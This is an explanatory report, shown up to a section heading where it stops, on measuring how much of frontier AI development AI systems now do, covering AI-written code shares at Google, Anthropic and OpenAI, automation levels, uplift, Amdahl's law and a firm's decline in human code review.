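# How much of frontier AI development is done by AI: measured shares of code, data, evaluations and experiments, 2023–2026

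## The stages of building a frontier model and four ways to measure AI's part

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Their main products are large language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to produce text, computer code and, more recently, long sequences of actions on a computer. Since about 2023 these companies have also used their models to help build the next ones. This interests many people outside the companies because it could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account that draws on the company's internal data, describes this as something that has not yet happened and does not treat it as inevitable.

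Researchers usually call this use of AI "AI R&D automation", but they don't all define it the same way. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a workshop held by a policy centre at Georgetown University, defines it as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to any use of AI to carry out part of the research process, and measures the pace of progress separately. The second definition is safer because under CSET's, a tool that wrote half of a company's code but sped nothing up would not count as automation, and people disagree about whether such tools speed up progress.

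### From raw text to a finished model

Anthropic divides model development into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). Both are part of every stage below.

The work starts with data. Engineers collect web pages, books, computer code and licensed archives, then remove duplicates, broken pages and material they do not want the model to learn from. There is far too much data for anyone to read more than a sample, so the cleaning rules are written as programs. An AI model can help at this stage by judging which documents to keep or by writing new ones, called synthetic data.

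Training also needs a great deal of software. Some of it feeds data to thousands of chips and splits the calculations among them, and some saves copies of the half-trained model so that a hardware fault does not destroy weeks of progress. AI models help write, test and repair this code. In one example from Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude, the company's model, access to the computers and a few lines of text about the problem. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix. Anthropic estimates that a person would have needed two to three days. The company chose this example to make a point, but it shows the kind of work involved.

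Pretraining is the first and largest training stage. The model reads a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and then receives the token that really came next. For a text of T tokens, training tries to make this quantity small:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the correct token xₜ after reading the tokens before it, and the sum runs over all T positions. L is low when the model gives high probabilities to the correct tokens. After each batch of text, the software slightly adjusts the model's billions of internal numbers to lower L. The text supplies the correct answers, so people don't have to write them, but they do have to watch the run. Chan and colleagues say this monitoring relies on rules of thumb and interventions on the fly. Models can help by reading the run's measurements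 and diagnosing faults, though the same researchers find little data on how well that works.

After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training teaches it to follow them, using worked examples of good answers, feedback on which of two answers is better, and practice tasks that a program can check, such as fixing a bug so that the software passes its tests. For feedback and practice tasks, developers mostly use reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever tended to score well. Models can write the examples, give the feedback and build the practice tasks.

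Developers evaluate a model throughout its development. They run each version on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with fixed scoring, and test it for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release. Models can write the test questions, play the user and mark the answers. A model that marks answers is called a model judge.

Decisions about which experiments to run can come at any stage. Researchers test ideas at small scale before committing chips to a large run, and the choice matters a lot because there are never enough chips for every idea. Models can propose and rank ideas, run experiments that someone else has specified, and analyse the results. Anthropic reports that Claude matches or outperforms skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to pursue.

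Real development does not follow this sequence neatly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, considered sorting AI research tasks into pretraining, post-training and running the finished model, but decided against it because writing code for experiments would appear in several stages and some tasks would fit none. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) instead sorts over sixty tasks into six categories that follow the research cycle. The list is modelled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 American occupations and their tasks, which is too coarse to use directly. For the occupation closest to AI researcher, the first task in O\*NET is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which describes nearly everything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's list includes tasks as specific as monitoring a training run and fixing it when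 something goes wrong. Epoch AI compiled the list from a literature review and brainstorming, and presents it as a first attempt.

### The tools, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic says that until 2023 its staff worked much like those of any technology company, writing code and documents on laptops. The most common AI aid was code completion, in which a model suggests the rest of a line or function while the programmer types. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, from 2024, describes assistants such as Copilot as already in use at large scale. Programmers also used chat assistants, describing what they needed and pasting the short piece of code they received into an editor by hand, so the model got no feedback on whether the code ran. From early 2025, coding agents removed this limit by editing files, running code and correcting their own work over many steps. Anthropic released its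 own agent, Claude Code, as a research preview in February of that year. In 2026, agents delegate hours of work to other agents. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*.

### Four quantities

Four figures about Anthropic that became public in 2026 can all be true, because they measure different things. The company put Claude's share of its merged code, the changes accepted into the shared codebase, at more than 80%. It also said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, Mint reports. In informal polls, employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had access to internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. The last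 two figures appear in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

The AI-written share is the fraction of some output, such as lines of code, training tokens or test questions, that a model produced. Calculating it requires choosing a unit, deciding which output to include (only merged code, or also throwaway scripts), and adopting a rule or software for attributing each unit to a person or a model. The share doesn't measure whether the output was good or needed.

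The automation level describes how the model and the person divide a single task. Epoch AI rates each of its tasks from 0 to 5, and Anthropic uses the same scale under the labels AL0 to AL5.

| Level | Name | What the model does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not used | Nothing useful | Everything |
| 1 | Marginal | Occasional lookups, brainstorming, polishing of text | Works as before |
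| 2 | Assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives, and reviews everything |
| 3 | Collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces |
| 4 | Leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course, approves |
| 5 | Autonomous | Completes the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI concedes that its ratings are quite subjective. They are also ranks, so level 4 is more automated than level 2 but not twice as automated, and an average over many tasks has no clear meaning. This is one reason to report the share of work that has reached a given level, as Anthropic does with its figure of 26% for level 4.

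Uplift is how many times more work a person completes in a given time with AI than without it. If a job takes ten hours without AI and four with it, the uplift on that job is 10 ÷ 4 = 2.5. People change what they do once they have AI, so METR (2026), in a note on task substitution, separates three measures. Uplift on old tasks compares how long the tasks that filled a working day before AI take with and without it. Uplift on new tasks makes the same comparison for the tasks people choose once AI is available. Uplift in value compares the value of what people produce with and without AI. In its survey of AI users, METR (2026) describes value as what "you, your team or your leadership would find valuable".

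The uplift measured on a new task can be much larger than the value of the work. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and that the engineer in charge estimated the same work would have taken a person four years. The uplift on that task is very large. But Anthropic presents it as work that would not have been done otherwise, so its value is whatever the fixes were worth, which may be much less than four years of an engineer's salary.

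A related measure, labor acceleration, covers a company's whole workforce. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a labor acceleration of Y as AI help that is as useful for making more powerful AI as having all employees work Y times faster, when the company spends as much on computing for the AI as on salaries. The essay notes that fivefold labor acceleration need not make research five times faster, because labor is only one input to research.

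Acceleration of progress is the capability that models gain per year now divided by the capability they gained per year in some earlier period. At a value of 2, a developer covers in one year what used to take two. For example, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR reported that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years to October 2025. The result depends on how capability is measured and which earlier period is chosen. A developer can also accelerate by buying more chips or hiring better people, so attributing the acceleration to AI requires separate evidence.

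### One team, four readings

Suppose ten engineers maintain the training code at a hypothetical AI developer. In the first year they use code completion and merge 10,000 lines a month. The tool writes 8,000 of those lines, so the AI-written share is 80%. But the engineers still decide on every change, start every function and read every suggestion before accepting it, so this counts as level 2 on Epoch AI's scale.

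In the second year the team moves to coding agents. An engineer tells an agent that the program for saving copies of the model fails on the new chips. The agent finds the fault, rewrites the code and runs the tests, and the engineer approves the result. This is level 4. A job like this used to take an engineer ten hours. Now the engineer spends one hour writing the request, five reading a long and unfamiliar change, and three repairing a part that passed the tests but would have corrupted the saved copies. The total is nine hours, so the uplift is 10 ÷ 9, or about 1.1.

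By the third year the agents make fewer mistakes and the engineer needs only two hours per job, so the uplift is 5. The team now prepares a hundred experiments each month instead of twenty, but it still has only enough chips to run twenty. It picks a slightly better twenty from the larger pool, and the developer's models gain 11 points on a benchmark index that year instead of the usual 10. Progress has accelerated by a factor of 1.1. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law here, the rule in computing that the parts of a process that have not sped up limit its overall speed.

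Conversely, if the team got five times as many chips but lost every AI tool, the AI-written share would be zero, yet the developer's models might well improve faster than before.

Converting one quantity to another therefore takes assumptions, and people who work with the same figures disagree about which ones to make. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its engineers merged eight times as much code per day as they once had. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, applied standard economic models, and concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. He labels this his own opinion and notes that others at METR disagree. His estimate is a large effect but far smaller than eightfold, and it depends on an assumption about code quality that can't be tested by counting lines.

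### Whose AI

"AI-made" can refer to a company's own models, to another company's models or, by loose counting, to ordinary software.

A developer's own models matter most for recursive self-improvement, because only they can form a loop in which each better model helps build the next. They may also be stronger than any model outsiders can examine. CSET reports that companies often use new models internally for AI research before releasing them, so a judgement based on released products can lag behind what staff are using.

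Other companies' models contribute to a developer's work. Engineers may use a rival's coding tool, and data collectors pick up text from many different chatbots on the public web, whether they want it or not. A developer may also deliberately train on the answers of a competitor's model. All of this raises the AI-written share, but it doesn't show whether the developer's own models can improve themselves.

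Long before language models, programmers used generators that turn a short specification into thousands of lines of routine code, and data engineers used scripts to delete duplicate pages. Anthropic acknowledges that the lines it does not attribute to Claude in its own figure include auto-generated code that no person wrote by hand. Suppose that, of the invented team's 10,000 lines, the model produced 8,000, a generator produced 1,200, and the engineers typed 800. The AI-written share is 80% of all lines, but the engineers typed only 8%, because the generator produced the other 12%. Leaving the generator's lines out of the count raises the AI-written share to 8,000 ÷ 8,800, or about 91%.

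## How much of the code is written by AI, and how companies count it

Most public figures for the AI-written share of code come from executives speaking to investors, customers or reporters. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code (McKenna 2024, *Over 25% of Google’s code is now written by AI*), which engineers then "reviewed and accepted" (The Pragmatic Engineer, *The Pulse #113*). By April 2025 he had put the share above 30% (Kanchwala 2026, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*). A year later he said it was 75%, up from 50% the previous fall (Pichai 2026, *Cloud Next ‘26*).

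Journalists have gathered most of the other companies' figures. An Anthropic spokesperson gave a range of 70% to 90% in January 2026, according to Nolan's *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (2026). The same article quotes Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying that AI was generating about 30% of his company's code in April 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put his company's share at roughly 80% at a conference in spring 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026). Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) also gives a figure of 65% for Snap, the company behind Snapchat.

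*AI in software engineering at Google* (Chandra and Tabachnyk, 2024) published a different kind of figure before Pichai spoke to investors. The table lists it with the other figures.

| Date | Company | AI-written share | What the company counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Google | 50% | Characters entered in the code editor, leaving out pasted text | Chandra and Tabachnyk |
| October 2024 | Google | More than 25% | New code that AI generated and engineers accepted | McKenna |
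| Before February 2025 | Anthropic | Low single digits | Merged code | Anthropic |
| April 2025 | Google | More than 30% | New code | Kanchwala |
| April 2025 | Microsoft | About 30% | Code, with no further definition | Nolan |
| Fall 2025 | Google | 50% | New code | Pichai |
| January 2026 | Anthropic | 70–90% | Code across the company, with no further definition | Nolan |
| April 2026 | Google | 75% | New code that AI generated and engineers approved | Pichai |
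| April 2026 | Snap | 65% | Code, with no further definition | Semafor |
| Spring 2026 | OpenAI | About 80% | Code across the company, with no further definition | The Next Web |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | More than 80% | Lines merged to production that software attributes to Claude | Anthropic |
| Mid-2026 | Anthropic | 90% or more | All code, including scripts and experiments, as its leaders estimate it | Anthropic |

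Semafor reports that Meta aimed to reach levels of AI-written code similar to Google's by the middle of 2026. Other press reports from April describe the internal goal as having 65% of Meta's engineers use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. A target for the share of engineers is easy to confuse with a target for the share of code. If all engineers wrote the same amount, 65% of them just reached the threshold, and the others used no AI, Meta would meet its goal with an AI-written share of 0.65 × 0.75, or about 49%.

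The figures for Google and Microsoft cover all of those companies' code, including search, advertising and office software. Only some of Google's engineers build its Gemini models, so the AI-written share of the models' training code could be higher or lower than the company-wide 75%. Anthropic and OpenAI focus more on AI development, so their figures are more direct evidence of how much of it AI does, though some of their code runs websites, apps and billing.

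Percentages also make growth hard to follow, because they cannot go above 100. The ratio of AI-written code to all other code is easier to compare over time. At 25% there is one AI-written line for every three others, at 50% one for every one, and at 75% three for every one. If Google used the same definition throughout, the ratio tripled in the year to fall 2025 and tripled again in about half a year. That assumption is doubtful, because the tools changed a good deal over those eighteen months.

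### Google: from accepted suggestions to agents

Chandra and Tabachnyk explain how Google counted when code completion was the main tool. Engineers accepted a suggestion with one tab or click, and Google calculated

AI-written share = A / (A + T)

where A is the number of characters in accepted suggestions and T is the number of characters that engineers typed by hand. The 50% in June 2024 meant that engineers accepted as many characters as they typed.

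The same engineers report an acceptance rate of 37%, which is the number of suggestions accepted divided by the number that stayed on screen for more than 750 milliseconds while the engineer was not typing. This differs from the AI-written share of code, because an engineer can reject most suggestions and still have a high AI-written share if the accepted ones are long.

In October 2024, a few months after the 50% figure, Pichai gave investors a figure of just over 25%. The two percentages more likely have different denominators than reflect a halving in engineers' use of AI. The formula behind the 50% leaves out pasted text and code that never passed through the editor, such as the output of generators. Suppose that 1,000 characters of new code consist of 250 from accepted suggestions, 250 typed by hand and 500 that engineers pasted or a generator produced. The formula gives 250 ÷ 500, or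 50%, while the share of all new code is 250 ÷ 1,000, or 25%. I chose these numbers to fit, and the gap may have other causes, such as engineers accepting suggestions and then deleting them before they submit the code.

The formula also leaves out code written by agents, because nobody types those characters or accepts them as suggestions. If an engineer types 200 characters, accepts 200 suggested ones and has an agent write another 3,600, the formula still gives 50%, although AI wrote 3,800 of the 4,000 characters, or 95%. Any figure that includes agents needs another rule. Pichai's 2026 announcement gives none beyond the phrase "AI-generated and approved by engineers", and engineers can approve code with very different amounts of attention. An engineer reads a line or two before accepting a code completion, but may approve several hundred lines from an agent at once.

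By autumn 2026, Pichai had told a podcast that the 75% figure was now "like meaningless" because AI influences every part of the code that Google touches, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. His objection is reasonable, though "influences" is much broader than "generates". If a line counts whenever a model suggested, checked or explained it, the share will be close to 100% at any company with modern tools and will no longer be useful for comparing companies.

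Google now quotes figures for code output and errors that do not include the share written by AI. Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question* reports that Google's engineers submitted 30% more code changes, and had to reverse a third fewer, in the four weeks after they received Argon, its new Gemini model. On the third-quarter earnings call, Pichai said that teams working on Chrome, advertising and search had used Argon to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*. Mint cautions that results from the weeks after a launch do not show how much of the change is due to AI, or whether it will last.

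### Anthropic's 80% and 90%

Anthropic measured the AI-written share of its code at more than 80% for May 2026, while its leaders have said publicly that Claude writes 90% or more. Anthropic explains the difference in a footnote, which is the most detailed explanation any of these companies has given of how it counted a recent figure.

Part of the difference between the measured 80% and the leaders' estimate of 90% comes from scripts and experimental code. A researcher who wants to know why a training run looks odd might ask Claude for a sixty-line script, look at the chart it draws and never open the script again. The leaders' estimate includes such code, but the measured share leaves it out because it is never merged. A lot of experimental work in AI research happens in code of this kind, so the 80% excludes some of the code closest to research.

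Anthropic also says its attribution software has gaps. A company can record what its model writes and match those records against lines added to the shared codebase. The match may fail if, say, an engineer copies code out of a chat window or reorganises a file before merging it. Unmatched lines then lower Claude's measured share, even if Claude wrote them.

The last part is the auto-generated code that stays in the total. Anthropic's figures suggest that this part and the gaps are large. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the remaining 20% would be 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 times everything the engineer merged per day in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be typing 60% more than they did before they had agents, especially when some of them say they have stopped typing code. Much of the remainder is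 probably generator output and lines that Claude wrote but that weren't matched to it. The remainder would fall to the 2024 level only if the measured share were 87.5%. This check is rough, because the two figures may not cover the same staff and the same code, but it supports the claim that 80% is on the low side.

The 90% figure is still an estimate by Anthropic's leaders. News reports tend to feature this larger number. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) puts the estimate in its headline and separates it from the measured share only in the text. The January range of 70% to 90% and the May figure of more than 80% do not establish a trend, because the ranges overlap and the spokesperson gave no definition in January.

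### One thousand lines, counted six ways

An invented example shows how much the counting rules alone can change the result. A team merges 1,000 lines of code in a week. An agent wrote 600 that nobody changed and 150 that engineers then edited. Engineers accepted 100 as completions and typed 50 by hand, and build tools generated the last 100.

| Counting rule | Calculation | AI-written share |
|---|---|---|
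| Only agent lines that nobody changed | 600 ÷ 1,000 | 60% |
| Accepted completions against typed lines, as in Google's 2024 formula | 100 ÷ 150 | 67% |
| All agent lines | 750 ÷ 1,000 | 75% |
| All agent lines and completions | 850 ÷ 1,000 | 85% |
| The same, plus 1,000 lines of AI-written scripts that nobody merged | 1,850 ÷ 2,000 | 92.5% |
| All agent lines and completions, leaving out build output | 850 ÷ 900 | 94% |

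The team did the same work in every row, and its engineers typed 5% of the merged lines. The 150 edited lines are the hardest to assign. An engineer may have corrected one variable name in a line or rewritten almost all of it, but a line-by-line rule has to credit the whole line to either the engineer or the AI. Failing to identify AI-written lines can change the share as much as the choice of rule does. If the software misses a fifth of the agent's 750 lines, the share under the "all agent lines" rule falls from 75% to 60%.

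Counting unmerged scripts raises the share from 85% to 92.5% in this example, and there is no natural limit to how many scripts an agent can write. With 9,000 lines of scripts instead of 1,000, the share would be 98.5%, even though the merged code would be the same. A figure that includes throwaway code can therefore keep rising just because agents have become cheap to run.

In spring 2026, Google reported that AI wrote 75% of its code, OpenAI about 80%, and Anthropic more than 80%. These figures are probably a poor basis for ranking the companies, because changing one counting rule can shift a company's figure by more than the gaps between them.

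### Engineers who say 100%

Some staff say AI writes all of their code. Nolan reports that Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code at Anthropic, said in January 2026 that he had not written any code by hand for more than two months, not even small edits. He had submitted 22 pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) on one day and 27 the day before. An OpenAI researcher who posts under the name Roon also put the share at 100%, and an Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they had not written any code for about five months.

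There is little reason to doubt these statements, but they describe only who typed the code. With 27 pull requests in an eight-hour day, Cherny had less than 18 minutes for each, including the time to ask for the change and check the result. He contributed by requesting and approving changes, which the AI-written share doesn't count. People who have stopped typing code are probably also more likely to post about it than colleagues who still write it by hand. Cherny said that "pretty much 100%" of code across the rest of Anthropic was AI-generated, while a spokesperson gave 70% to 90% for the company and about 90% for Claude Code itself.

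Brockman's 80% for OpenAI is also loose. He added that it was hard to know what percentage AI was not writing, so the figure sounds more like an impression than a count. OpenAI has published firmer data on how much its staff use the tools. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly everyone at OpenAI uses Codex, the company's coding agent, and that the median researcher there generated more than 50 times as many output tokens with Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026 as in November 2025. But near-universal use is compatible with almost any AI-written share of the code, because someone who gives Codex one small job a week counts as a user. Token counts don't measure that share either, because tokens can go into explanations, plans and abandoned drafts as well as merged code.

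### Estimates from public code

Researchers outside the companies can't see editor logs, so they study code that programmers publish, much of it on GitHub, a platform for storing and sharing software. Nolan cites a January 2026 study in *Science* that estimated AI wrote about 29% of Python functions from the United States and a smaller share elsewhere. Python is a programming language that AI researchers use heavily, and a function is a named block of code that does one job.

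The usual way to make such an estimate is to train a classifier. Researchers collect code that people wrote, for example before language models were available, and code that they know a model produced. A program learns the statistical differences between the two and then labels code of unknown origin. It will make mistakes in both directions, so the fraction it labels as AI-written is not yet the answer. If p is the true share, s the fraction of AI-written functions that the classifier catches and f the fraction of human-written functions that it wrongly flags, then the flagged fraction q is

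q = s·p + f·(1 − p), and therefore p = (q − f) / (s − f)

A classifier's estimate of the AI-written share depends on how often it wrongly flags human code. For example, with invented error rates, if a classifier flags 29% of functions, catches 80% of AI-written ones and wrongly flags 5% of human ones, the true share is (0.29 − 0.05) ÷ (0.80 − 0.05), or 32%. If it wrongly flags 15% of human ones, the true share is (0.29 − 0.15) ÷ (0.80 − 0.15), or about 22%. Researchers therefore need a good estimate of the false alarm rate, which gets harder to make over time because newer models write differently and programmers pick up habits from them.

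The 29% is still far below the 70% to 90% that Anthropic gave in the same month. Part of the gap comes from the unit, since the study counts functions and Anthropic probably counts lines, and part from timing, since the code in a published study is older than the publication. I doubt that counting rules explain all of it, because they changed the share in the invented example only between 60% and 94%. Programmers on GitHub include students, hobbyists and people whose employers forbid AI tools, whereas Anthropic's engineers work at the company that makes Claude Code. Nolan notes that software companies outside the leading laboratories also report much lower shares, with Salesforce near Microsoft's 30%.

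Another way to measure AI's share is to count commits, which are saved sets of changes. Some coding agents add their name to the descriptions of the commits they make. Counting these signatures gives a minimum for the agent's commits, since users can remove them, but a signed commit may also contain lines that a person wrote. The total number of commits is also growing fast. According to Anthropic, GitHub received roughly one billion in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a pace of about 14 billion a year. An agent's share of commits measured in early 2026 could be badly out of date by that summer.

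As a rough estimate, if people made all of the billion commits in 2025 and still make that many a year, agents make 13 of every 14 commits at the 2026 pace, or 93%. Both assumptions are doubtful. Automated programs were making commits before language models existed, agents were already in use in 2025, and people who use agents may commit their work in smaller pieces. Most commits also have nothing to do with building AI models.

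### Forecasts about code

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI handling most or all of software engineering from start to finish, Nolan reports. That forecast falls between July 2026 and January 2027. If it is judged by the share of lines of code written by AI, Anthropic and OpenAI were already at about 80% or more before July 2026, and Google was at 75%.

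Amodei's forecast, however, covers software engineering from start to finish, which includes deciding what to build, checking that it works and approving the change. According to Anthropic's own account from mid-2026, people still supply the goals, and human review has become a bottleneck because there is so much more code. If an engineer spends the day reviewing agents' work and types no code, the AI-written share is 100%, but the forecast is still unmet because a person is doing part of the job.

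Cherny made a milder prediction in the same month, that most of the industry would see figures similar to Anthropic's "in the coming months" and that some companies would take longer. Snap's 65% and Google's 75%, both from April, partly support this prediction. Both are company statements about company tools, and neither explains how AI-written code was counted.

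## From lines of code to finished work

The number of lines of code that a typical Anthropic engineer merges per day was flat from 2021 to 2024 and has since risen eightfold. The rise began in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and sped up in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer. Anthropic says the eightfold figure is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines measure quantity and not quality. The company does not reward staff for lines, which removes one reason to pad the count, but models often write longer code than a person would for the same job.

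Pull requests have increased much less than lines of code. According to Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, engineers merged 67% more pull requests per day as use of Claude Code spread, at a time when staff wrote 70–90% of the code with its help. An Anthropic spokesperson also gave the 70–90% range in January 2026, so the 67% figure probably dates from around then, before lines of code had reached eight times their old level.

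In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, objects to measuring productivity by the share of code written by AI, because nobody knows how to convert that share into a speedup for engineers. Redwood grants that some versions of the share, such as the proportion of merged lines written by AI, have some predictive value.

### Amdahl's law

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the speedup of a whole job when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a job takes one unit of time without AI. A fraction p of that time goes on tasks that AI speeds up, and 1 − p goes on everything else. If AI makes the first part s times faster, that part takes p/s, and the whole job takes (1 − p) + p/s. Speed is the inverse of time, so

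speedup = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose an engineer spends 40% of the working day writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reading colleagues' code, attending meetings and waiting for tests. If AI makes the coding five times faster, the overall speedup is 1 ÷ (0.6 + 0.08), or 1.47. If coding takes no time at all, the speedup is 1 ÷ 0.6, or 1.67, so making coding five times faster already gives most of the possible gain.

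AI can also add work. If the engineer spends a tenth of the original time on extra review, the job takes 0.6 + 0.08 + 0.1 = 0.78 of the original time, and the speedup falls from 1.47 to 1.28. If extra review takes 0.32 of the original time, there is no speedup.

| Share of the job spent coding | Coding 5 times faster | The same, with extra review | Coding takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.06 | 1.25 |
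| 40% | 1.47 | 1.28 | 1.67 |
| 60% | 1.92 | 1.61 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 2.78 | 2.17 | 5.00 |

The AI-written share does not appear in the formula, so a share near 100% is compatible with an s close to 1.

By the same formula, writing eight times as many lines of code may speed up the whole job by much less. Even if coding now takes no time, an engineer can finish the same list of work eight times faster only if coding used to fill at least 87.5% of the job. If coding filled 40% of the job and became eight times faster, the whole job would go 1.54 times faster. Kwa estimates that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. If coding became eight times faster, that would require coding to have filled over 57% of the job, unless researchers also changed what they worked on.

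Engineers probably took on more projects that need a lot of code as code became easier to produce. Amdahl's law leaves this out because it assumes a fixed list of work. Engineers can also run several agents at once and do something else meanwhile. This raises s, the speedup on AI-assisted tasks, when measured in the engineer's own time, but the tasks that AI has not sped up still limit the overall speedup.

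### Quality and review inside Anthropic

How much review AI-written code needs depends on how often it is right. Anthropic sorts its Claude Code sessions into four levels of difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems in which the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. It counts a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On open-ended problems, the success rate rose from about 26% in late 2025 to 76% in May 2026.

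A Claude model does the scoring, and model judges have biases. A score based on the session also misses bugs that surface weeks later. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the rate in the short term. If engineers hand over harder problems as the model improves, the rate understates the improvement. Even if the 76% rate is accurate, about one open-ended session in four fell short, and engineers have to check every session because they don't know beforehand which ones will.

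Working code can still be hard for another engineer to understand and extend. Anthropic relies on staff opinion to judge this aspect of Claude's code. Many employees think Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026, though not all agree. Anthropic expects it to be better within a year. These employees know the codebase well, but they work for the company that sells Claude, and nobody has published a blind comparison of Claude's code and human code at Anthropic.

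Anthropic also uses Claude to review every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws before it is merged. The company ran this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service.

Those bugs had already got past Anthropic's engineers, so catching a third of them adds to human review. But the test can't show whether the tool could replace human review, because the sample includes only bugs that caused incidents, not those that people caught before release. Anthropic also gives no rate of false alarms, which matters because a reviewer that flags every change would catch every bug. And the incidents were on a website, where failures are visible, whereas a bug in training code may just make a model slightly worse.

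People have become the bottleneck. Suppose an engineer used to spend 10% of the day reviewing colleagues' code. If each engineer now produces eight times as many lines, reviewing them at the same speed would take 80% of the day. Engineers can avoid this by reading faster, reading only the risky changes, or leaving more to the automated reviewer. Anthropic does not report how its engineers divide their attention.

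### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software to other businesses and is not an AI laboratory. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within twelve months. The firm paid for unlimited use of Claude Code and a similar tool, Cursor.

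The 564 developers who were active for at least three months averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. The share that the company labelled as AI-authored rose from almost nothing to about 90%. Even if pull requests measured productivity perfectly and AI caused the whole increase, productivity would only have roughly doubled while the AI-authored share reached 90%.

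AI probably caused only part of the rise. To isolate its effect, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they first used AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had not changed. They prefer an estimate of a gain of 1.46 times at the level of use in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as use accumulated.

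The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. A developer who ships more also accumulates more AI-written lines, so heavy use may be partly a result of high output. Estimates of a single average jump in output at adoption ranged from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method, and one was not distinguishable from zero. The researchers treat the firm as close to a best case because it had generous budgets and many new code repositories. Adoption raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older ones the increase was 12% and not statistically significant.

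Developers told to produce more pull requests do not appear to have cut the same work into smaller pieces. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and lines changed per developer rose about 2.4 times. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. Pull requests that fixed bugs grew faster than those that added features, but the researchers can't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones that AI had introduced. The firm's spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026.

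The larger change was in review. Because the company had also grown, its total number of pull requests reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them reached 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%.

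The number of pull requests with no human review grew more than their share of the total. Before the rise, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. After it, there were 310 pull requests for every earlier 100, and about 99 of them had no human review. That is roughly nine times as many, assuming both sets of figures start from the same months.

The firm therefore avoided losing its gain to extra review by reviewing less. Whether that was a good decision depends on whether the unread code causes problems later. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But their measures don't capture outages or code that becomes hard to maintain, and both can take longer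 to appear than the study lasted.

### From code to releases

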